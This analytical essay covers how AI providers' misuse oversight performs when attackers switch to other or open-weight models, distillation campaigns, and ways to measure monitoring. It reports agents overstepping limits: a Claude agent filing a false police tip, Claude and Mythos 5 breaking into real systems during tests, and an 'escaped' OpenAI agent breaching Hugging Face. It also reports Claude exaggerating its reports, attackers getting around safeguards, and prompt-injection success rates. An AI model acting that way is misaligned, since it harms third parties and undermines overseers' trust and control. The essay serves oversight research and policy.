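The legal case for controlling the weights themselves is stronger, because handing over weights is more clearly a transfer of the technology. But a control on weights has to come before their release. In July Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which scored close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. If researchers find a dangerous ability in Kimi K3, Moonshot can stop offering the model on its own servers, but it can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded.

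## What oversight achieves when other models can do the same

Blocking a harmful agent prevents harm only if its operator gives up or does worse with another model. Moving to another model can take very little effort. MJ Rathbun's operator was already switching among providers, and FoloToy soon had Kumma talking through another company's chatbot.

### A rough measure

Three numbers give a rough idea of what a provider's oversight achieves:

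harm prevented = d × (1 − s × q)

Here d is the share of the harm that the provider stops on its own model, s is the share of stopped users who switch to another model, and q is how much they achieve there compared with before. The result is the share of the original harm prevented.

Suppose a provider stops 80% of the harm, and three quarters of the people responsible carry on with another model. If the other model is nearly as useful to them (q = 0.9), the provider has prevented 26% of the harm. If it is much less useful (q = 0.3), the provider has prevented 62%. The table adds two variations, and all the numbers are invented.

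| Case | d | s | q | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitute | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Good substitute, better detection | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Good substitute, fewer people carry on | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Poor substitute | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.62 |

When a good substitute exists, even a large improvement in detection adds only five percentage points. The provider would gain more by making it harder to switch to the substitute.

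The formula assumes that the people who carry on are typical of everyone the provider stops, which is probably wrong. Suppose ten professional groups cause 90% of the harm, 90 amateurs cause the rest, and only the professionals carry on. If each group or amateur counts equally, s is 0.1, and with q = 0.9 the formula gives 0.73. It is better to weight s by the harm each one does, which makes s 0.9 and gives the correct result, 0.15.

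The formula also leaves out several benefits of a block. An attacker who loses a week changing models may find that the target has repaired the flaw. Switching also takes money and effort, since it may require new accounts, new software or expensive hardware. If the attacker moves to another provider, that company has a chance to notice. The first provider may already know enough to warn the victims, and it can use what it learned to catch the next attacker, as Anthropic did when it built a classifier after the 2025 extortion case. But no provider can see an attacker who moves to a downloaded model, which makes later harm harder to detect.

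The availability of other models matters much less for accidents. PocketOS did not want its database deleted, so it had no reason to switch models to avoid a check that would prevent the deletion. But if a provider raises too many false alarms, even an honest operator may switch to a model with fewer checks.

### Other hosted models

Many attackers already use more than one model, so they can easily switch if one provider stops them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this use of several models as a growing trend among the groups the company shuts down. One influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails and develop malware, and asked it what more they could automate with DeepSeek,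 a Chinese model. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they did so.

In 2024, OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called A2Z. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude that OpenAI linked to the same people. This doesn't prove that the ban drove them to Claude, because they may have been using both companies' models all along.

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the malware developers in the 2025 report abilities they couldn't have found elsewhere. ChatGPT refused their openly malicious requests, so they asked for pieces of code that also have innocent uses. If OpenAI is right, q was close to 1 for these people, so banning them prevented little harm, but ChatGPT had also added little to the harm before the ban.

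A refusal in a later case seems to have changed even less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models (many of them Chinese) running on the organisation's own computers.

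OpenAI can't measure how much less effective the campaign was without ChatGPT's help, if at all. By the formula, the refusal may have achieved nothing. But the user's return to ChatGPT exposed the wider operation, and OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the tactics in the reports. The company would have learned less if it had closed the account at the first refusal.

Model quality may hardly matter in influence campaigns. In another operation in the same report, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributes such differences mainly to the popularity of the accounts that published the posts. A slightly weaker model would therefore have done nearly as well, and a social media company could have done more to limit the operation than any model provider by removing the popular accounts.

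Some operations divide their work among providers from the start. The fake dating apps that Anthropic shut down used Claude for about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but a small model from another developer suggested replies for the paid humans on the apps, and an image model made the profile pictures. Many other models can write flirtatious messages, so losing access to Claude alone would probably have interrupted the apps only briefly, which is a good reason for Anthropic to have told the other companies.

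The case of Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer known abroad as Z.ai, is better evidence that safeguards can make a difference. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's researchers tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve the hacking abilities of their next model, GLM-5.3, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results so much that they gave up on it. They switched to another American company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6 because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. They used Opus mainly to grade the other model's answers.

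Zhipu therefore had to use its second choice, and the stronger safeguards protected the most capable model. But one of the substitutes was itself an Anthropic model. A provider can make substitution harder without anyone else's cooperation by improving the safeguards on its older models or withdrawing them, though this would cause problems for customers who depend on those models.

### Open-weight models

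An attacker can avoid providers by running an open-weight model. How much capability the attacker gives up depends on how far such models trail the best hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, expresses this gap in months in *Open-weight models*, its collection of measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also expresses it in months.

| Measurement | Ability tested | How far open-weight models trail |
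|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Longer attacks on simulated networks | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking overall | 6–7 months |

The general gap has changed little in these figures. In hacking, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7. Epoch's later result falls within that range, but the two organisations use different tests, so we can't tell from it whether the gap has changed since. None of these figures covers biology, where a similar gap could matter more.

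AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks, but matched only Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer attacks. An agent that breaks into a network has to keep a long series of steps on track, so attackers who want an agent to work alone still lose more by switching to GLM-5.2 than those who want help with one step.

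A gap in months can also understate how far ahead the best hosted model is, because it measures only how long ago some hosted model first reached the open-weight model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The 3.4-month gap doesn't imply that an open-weight model would reach 60 in another 3.4 months. In hacking, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

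For many purposes, however, an attacker doesn't need the best model. The September 2025 espionage campaign relied on a version of Claude older than Opus 4.5. If AISI's comparison holds outside its tests, attackers could probably have run a similar campaign on a downloaded model by June 2026. Much legitimate work doesn't need the best model either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

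GLM-5.3 is already good enough to be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal gang. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users, so the attacks would have worked even on people whose browsers were up to date.

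Attackers with little money are further behind the best models. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. Attackers can close most of that gap by renting a larger open-weight model from a hosting company, but the host can then see their requests.

Developers have tried to make open-weight models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed the effect. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to work better, but finding all of it in so much text is hard, and the model may become less useful for legitimate work.

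The best-documented misuse involves images. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Providers of hosted image models can refuse every request for this material and still have little effect on the total, because people can make it with the modified models instead.

There is less evidence about text models, partly because providers have no records of what people do with models on private computers. The Chinese influence operation's use of local models became known only because one of its staff also used ChatGPT. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

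### Copying a model's abilities

Some developers train their own models on a hosted model's outputs so that their models acquire some of its abilities and become better substitutes for it. This technique, called distillation, is ordinary when a company uses its own model or has permission. Anthropic objects to large, covert campaigns that use fraudulent accounts, and in September 2026 it attributed such campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese companies. It published totals for five of them.

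| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

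The daily averages assume that Alibaba and Moonshot were active for the full three months. DeepSeek's average is well above Moonshot's, although DeepSeek's total is about half as large. The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, got their data less directly. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records.

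The known scale of distillation has grown quickly. In February, Anthropic first accused three companies of making 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts (Fortune, 2026). In a June letter to US senators, it said Alibaba alone had made nearly 29 million through 25,000 accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September total for Alibaba is more than five times as large, but the periods overlap, and Anthropic doesn't explain how much of the increase happened after the letter and how much was earlier activity it discovered later.

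Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A coding agent that needs 200 requests per task would reach that number in just over four tasks, so these accounts would not necessarily stand out by volume alone.

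Bans are also less effective against distillation than against an attack in progress. Banning a hacker can protect the next victim, but Anthropic can't take back the exchanges that Alibaba had already saved. Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train three generations of its Qwen models. Anthropic also found in experiments that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can significantly improve a model. A provider that needs several million exchanges to recognise a campaign may therefore act too late to prevent that improvement.

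The provider can instead make its outputs less useful to copy. The campaigns mostly targeted Claude's reasoning, the working it writes before an answer, because a model can learn more from the working than from the answer alone. Claude now produces a summary of its reasoning, and newer models have stricter technical limits on recovering the full version. These measures work even on accounts the provider hasn't identified, but honest customers can no longer read the full reasoning to see where an agent went wrong.

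A model trained to copy Claude from its answers does not inherit Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate programs on Anthropic's servers. It might learn Claude's habit of refusing if the training data contained refusals, but the company doing the copying can leave those out.

According to Anthropic, a distilled model can also help people with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because better reasoning is useful for almost everything. Anthropic doesn't publish the results of the experiments behind this claim, so readers can't judge the size of the effect.

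### When the substitute is the same model

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi model, forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

So someone who switched to Kimi to escape Anthropic's monitoring could have ended up back under it. Anthropic saw a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, upload surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and ask whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded working passwords for a Russian government database to Anthropic. The customers had no reason to expect an American company to receive any of this.

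The forwarding also makes q harder to estimate. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, an article for a Taiwanese news site, that a user impressed by one of these answers was partly judging Claude. Anyone who wants to know what an attacker could do without a provider has to test the downloaded weights, because an online service may be running something else.

### Replies and doubts

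The accused companies have said very little. 林 relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot declined to comment in September and that DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. Chen and Zhang (2026) write in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not responded to their newspaper, the state-run Global Times, about the June accusation. They quote Tian Feng, who accuses Anthropic of kicking away the ladder to hold back competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too.

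The Chinese government replied more forcefully after three US agencies accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of copying American models on an industrial scale. Its commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on the claims. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had offered no evidence. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses it to improve its own models. But the ministry's point doesn't answer the allegations about false identities and stolen cards.

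In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several independent experts called the accusation political or reckless, noted the lack of evidence and argued that copyright doesn't protect a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a new model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

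Xian left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was first available, but the timing still makes it unlikely that Moonshot relied mainly on Fable. The timing is no defence against the September allegations, which mostly concern Opus models that had been available for longer. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign doesn't mention Fable.

Outsiders still can't check most of Anthropic's evidence, which comes from the company's own records, and Anthropic competes with the businesses it accuses. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much any model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about China's AI industry as a whole. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much of the industry's progress depends on distillation. If very little of it does, open-weight models would keep improving at nearly the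 same rate even if providers stopped every distillation campaign.

Kratsios argued the opposite in April, saying that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare, a law and national security publication, doubted that the White House's plan at the time would worry Chinese developers. Alibaba's quick move to a second pool of accounts supports Lawfare's doubt, at least for now.

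### Moving misuse or buying time

One view is that provider oversight mostly moves misuse elsewhere. The operation against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead, makers of abuse images have their own tools, and Zhipu found another model to copy. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it defended Fable 5 by pointing out that Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws. If substitutes are that good, oversight mainly burdens honest customers, through stored conversations, identity checks and false alarms.

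The opposing view is that oversight gives defenders time to prepare. Where hosted models lead by several months, a provider can keep attackers away from the newest abilities for that long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's concern that this period is shrinking, which would leave defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. It adds that the open-weight models are also much cheaper to run.

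The formula can show what such a delay is worth. Suppose a new hacking ability appears first in a hosted model, and that d is 0.8 and s is 0.75 as before. Until open-weight models catch up, q is 0.3 and the provider prevents 62% of the harm. Afterwards, q is 0.9 and the provider prevents 26%. Over the first year, the provider prevents an average of 44% of the harm if catching up takes six months, and 35% if it takes three.

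These averages count only the attacks that the provider prevents directly. The delay helps more if defenders use it to remove the weakness, since otherwise the same attacks happen later. Browser developers, for example, could shorten the wait between publishing a security fix and delivering it, which would make attacks like those Epoch tested much less useful, whichever model the attacker used.

Some people think open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's escaped agent broke into its systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a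 week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could put a new model to work during an attack. Few hospitals do, so Papadatos's argument is more convincing for them.

Each view fits some kinds of harm better than others. Older models are good enough for propaganda, scams and abuse images, so a provider's refusal mostly sends people elsewhere. For long, largely automated attacks on networks, hosted models are still far enough ahead that restricting them is worthwhile. A provider that wants to minimize inconvenience to honest users should therefore put its strictest checks on abilities that other models lack, and relax them as those models catch up. Even when people can use another model, a provider has good reason not to take part in the harm, and its investigations can still help find victims.

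### Sharing information between providers

Providers can make switching harder by telling each other whom they have caught. OpenAI recognised the A2Z group on Claude because Anthropic had published a detailed report. OpenAI also gives industry partners technical traces of hacking groups, such as their server addresses. According to a summary by the security site OffSeq, the US agencies recommended in September that AI companies, cloud hosts and services that resell access to many models share what they know about distillation campaigns.

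Information about reseller networks is probably the most valuable for providers to share. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and MiniMax's shell company sold access to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. A provider that exposes one such network can help other providers act against several users at once. The companies the US agencies named had also used GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk, so a campaign that loses access to Claude can switch to another model.

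Providers have to share intelligence quickly to prevent users from switching to another model. Anthropic's report on the A2Z group came out after the group had used Claude. In Zhipu's case, an early warning to the other American company might have stopped the campaign at its second choice. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with partners where appropriate, but it doesn't say whether or when it gave that warning.

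The benefit of sharing also depends on where people go next. Suppose that of every 100 people a provider stops, 50 move to another hosted model, 25 move to an open-weight model on their own computers, and 25 give up. Suppose sharing then blocks half of the 50, and those 25 also turn to open-weight models. With d still at 0.8, if the hosted substitute has a q of 0.9 and the open-weight one has a q of 0.3, sharing raises the proportion of harm prevented from 38% to 50%. If both have a q of 0.9, the proportion stays at 26%.

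American companies also can't close off hosted models by themselves. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, which connects developers to many providers, showing that its customers had used Chinese models more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row by early September. To stop an attacker from moving from Claude to DeepSeek, Anthropic would need help from a company it accuses of fraud, in a country whose government is threatening to retaliate. The two sides could still warn each other about criminals who attack both countries, but their dispute over distillation gives each a reason to distrust the other's warnings.

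## How to tell whether a provider's oversight works

The value of a provider's oversight depends on how much of the harm done through its model it stops. Outsiders can rarely find that out, so a hospital choosing a provider or a regulator checking one has to rely mostly on what the provider chooses to publish.

Threat reports contain the most detail. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has identified, and says they "aren't typical misuse". The report leaves out every operation the company never noticed, as does Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts.

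Ban counts cover far more cases, but they include ordinary fraudsters as well as dangerous users. Closing a large batch of fake accounts can therefore raise the total without making anyone safer from cyberattacks.

A provider's records don't identify the harmful requests it missed. Bengio and colleagues say evidence about safeguards is lacking partly because the pace of new models makes realistic testing difficult. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders could confirm or refute. She is writing about the risk of people losing control of AI, but monitoring for misuse has the same problem. A customer can't compare Anthropic's monitoring with OpenAI's because the companies don't publish comparable figures.

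Five measures would help an outsider more than case studies and totals do.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead | What companies publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on planted cases | Testers run harmful tasks through ordinary-looking accounts and count how many the provider catches | Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones | Results for some classifiers, but no known figure for the monitoring of whole accounts |
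| Time to detection | Compare the time of the first harmful request with the time of the first alert | It leaves out cases the provider never found | Rough durations for a few cases |
| Harm before the response | Count the victims, stolen records or lost money up to the moment the provider acted | The provider may not know about every victim | Figures for a few cases |
| Return of banned users | Link new accounts to banned ones, or have testers try to come back | A provider that is bad at linking accounts will find few returns | Individual cases, but no known rate |
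| Wrongful closures | Have new reviewers examine a random sample of closed accounts | The reviewers may repeat the original mistake | Appeals and reversals, which don't give an error rate |

### Planting test cases

A planted case is a task that would be harmful if it were real, such as breaking into a network that the testers built themselves. The testers know which accounts are theirs, so they can count how many planted cases the monitoring misses. The staff who run the monitoring shouldn't know which accounts these are, or they may look harder than usual.

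The number of planted attacks in a test matters a great deal. A provider that catches 30 out of 30 could still have a fairly serious weakness, because a system that misses one attack in ten would get that result about 4% of the time. Catching 300 out of 300 would be much better evidence, because even a system that misses one in 100 would do that only about 5% of the time.

An outsider also needs to know how many tries the testers had. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten tries at prompt injection (feeding a model text designed to get around its safeguards) succeed about half the time. If the tries are independent, each one succeeds about 7% of the time. A company could then truthfully report that it stops 93% of attempts, even though about half of the attackers who try ten times get through.

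METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to providing a recall figure across several companies. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Monitoring systems caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an automated summary of METR's work. That figure doesn't carry over to customers' agents, whose operators may be trying to hide.

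A provider can estimate its recall more easily by using tips from outsiders. Suppose outsiders report 20 harmful accounts in a year, and the provider had already found 12 of them. Its recall is then about 60%, and if it found 90 harmful accounts in total, the true number is probably near 150. This method works only for harms that outsiders can see, so it would be better for propaganda than for quiet data theft. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the tips it receives are about accounts it had already found.

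A good test result is also of little use if the detector later stops working or doesn't cover all the traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on Anthropic's risk assessment, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. The discovery led Anthropic to revise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Providers could catch such gaps sooner by sending a few planted cases through every product each day.

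### Measuring speed and damage

Average time to detection can make a provider look worse when its oversight improves. Suppose ten harmful operations begin in a year. The provider finds six of them after two days each and misses the other four, so its average is two days. The next year, it improves its searches and finds the four old operations, each 150 days after it began. The average across all ten rises to 61 days, although the provider now knows about every case.

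A provider can avoid this problem by publishing the share of all planted cases that it caught within an hour, a day and a week, because the total then includes the cases it missed.

Even a quick response may come too late. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal group that went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another of the group's break-ins took only hours from first access to bulk data theft. A provider that detected every attack within 12 hours might still have been too late to protect either victim.

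A direct way to judge oversight is to count the harm done before the provider responded. For example, the hacker who attacked European political organisations with stolen keys had broken into at least a third of the targets by the time the campaign ended. But a provider sees only what the agent sends back, which may be exaggerated, as some of Claude's reports were in the 2025 espionage campaign. The victims have to confirm what they lost, and some may never find out they were attacked.

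### Testing bans

A low number of banned users found returning can mean that bans work or that the provider doesn't recognise people who come back. Until OpenAI found her second account, the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have counted as a banned user who stayed away. Testers can better measure whether bans work by getting themselves banned and then trying to return with new details.

To estimate how often it closes accounts wrongly, a provider could give 1,000 randomly chosen closed accounts to reviewers who had no part in the original decisions. If the reviewers found 20 mistakes, the error rate would be about 2%, give or take one percentage point. Business accounts would need their own sample, because they are a small part of the total.

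### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic was testing an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the agent's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. On 18 July the agent filled in a form indicating that it might know something about an unsolved murder.

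The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's warning to 7 October, 81 days after the agent sent the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. If that is right, most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the problem, and it warned the police less than three weeks later.

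Anthropic had a better view of this agent than it has of almost any customer's. It had set the task, and no operator was trying to mislead it. With a customer's agent, Anthropic might not know the purpose of the work or be able to link the requests into one session. Under the 30-day rule for its strongest models, Anthropic would have deleted an unflagged customer conversation about a month before it discovered this one. Under zero data retention, it would have had no records to search.

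So a customer's agent could probably do something similar without Anthropic ever noticing. We can't tell from this case how often that happens, because such a long delay may not be typical. Anthropic may also watch its customers more closely than its own tests, since its investigators look for outside attackers. And a false tip is a minor harm, very different from the cyberattacks and weapons work its systems are built to find. A customer might have noticed the mistake and reported it, though the police who received the tip did not.

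A more serious case took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it online. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) and found three of the incidents. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August, while collecting records to share with METR, and found in them a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

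Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, since a search that misses one case in five would still find all four about 41% of the time. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, apparently before it knew about the Philadelphia tip. The search may not have included that transcript, or Anthropic may have considered a false tip much less serious than a break-in.

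For its own tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the system blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut detection time from months to seconds. It might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, though, because that agent was supposed to use real websites.

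### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer and users didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

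Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This gives customers little lasting comfort, because models improve. The report covers models as of 15 July, before Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

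The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't read the examples, so they can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. But METR became less confident after seeing more of the evidence, which gives readers of the public version good reason to become less confident too.

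The review applies only indirectly to customers' agents. The monitoring that Anthropic describes in detail in this part of its report covers its own internal use of Claude. Anthropic argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through its own, and rates such harm from customers' use as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This part of the report also does not cover criminals who misuse a model that is working as intended.

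Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply to the criticism of its monitoring.

However, Anthropic has given METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company hardware and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence. Evaluators who work in a company's offices may grow sympathetic to it, or be reluctant to risk losing access that no other outsider has.

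For its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used extensive non-public data to assess the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

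An evaluator is still useful on those terms. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the evidence in Anthropic's report was too weak to support the conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A reader with only that report couldn't have made the same check.

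### Who can demand evidence

METR can ask for records but can't compel a company to provide them. Government testers also depend largely on cooperation, though they can publish findings that a company might have preferred to present itself. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. This exercise and the government tests of Fable 5's safeguards gave outsiders evidence about the model or its filters, but not about how quickly Anthropic would notice a customer's agent doing the same.

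Three sets of rules require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or major disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but it spells out a duty in the AI Act that has applied since August 2025 and that the European Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
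| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

These rules target severe harm. The Philadelphia tip injured nobody and would probably not have qualified under any of them. Much ordinary misuse, such as fraud by a customer's agent, would probably fall outside the American laws as well.

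The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident. If the Philadelphia tip had qualified, a 72-hour limit would have begun after the developer had been unaware of the activity for more than two months. A provider with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report, so a short list of reports does not prove safety. Regulators could correct for this by requiring reports to include the date the harmful activity began as well as the date it was discovered.

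The reports go to authorities rather than the public. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary without company names. The summaries may show how common severe incidents are, but they won't help a customer choose between providers.

Congress might also override the state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei points out that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. Neither the state laws nor the EU code requires a provider to publish its recall or its time to detection, so for now customers have to ask the provider for these figures.

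### Questions for a provider

A large customer can make the answers a condition of its contract.

- Recall: What share of planted harmful tasks did your monitoring catch, who designed them, and did they include accounts with zero data retention?
- Time to detection: What share of those tasks did you catch within an hour, a day and a week?
- Harm before the response: In the real cases you found last year, how many victims had the agent already reached when you stopped it, and how many of them confirmed it?
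- Return of banned users: When testers tried to come back after a ban, how many succeeded, and for how long?
- Wrongful closures: When new reviewers checked a random sample of closed business accounts, how many closures were mistakes?
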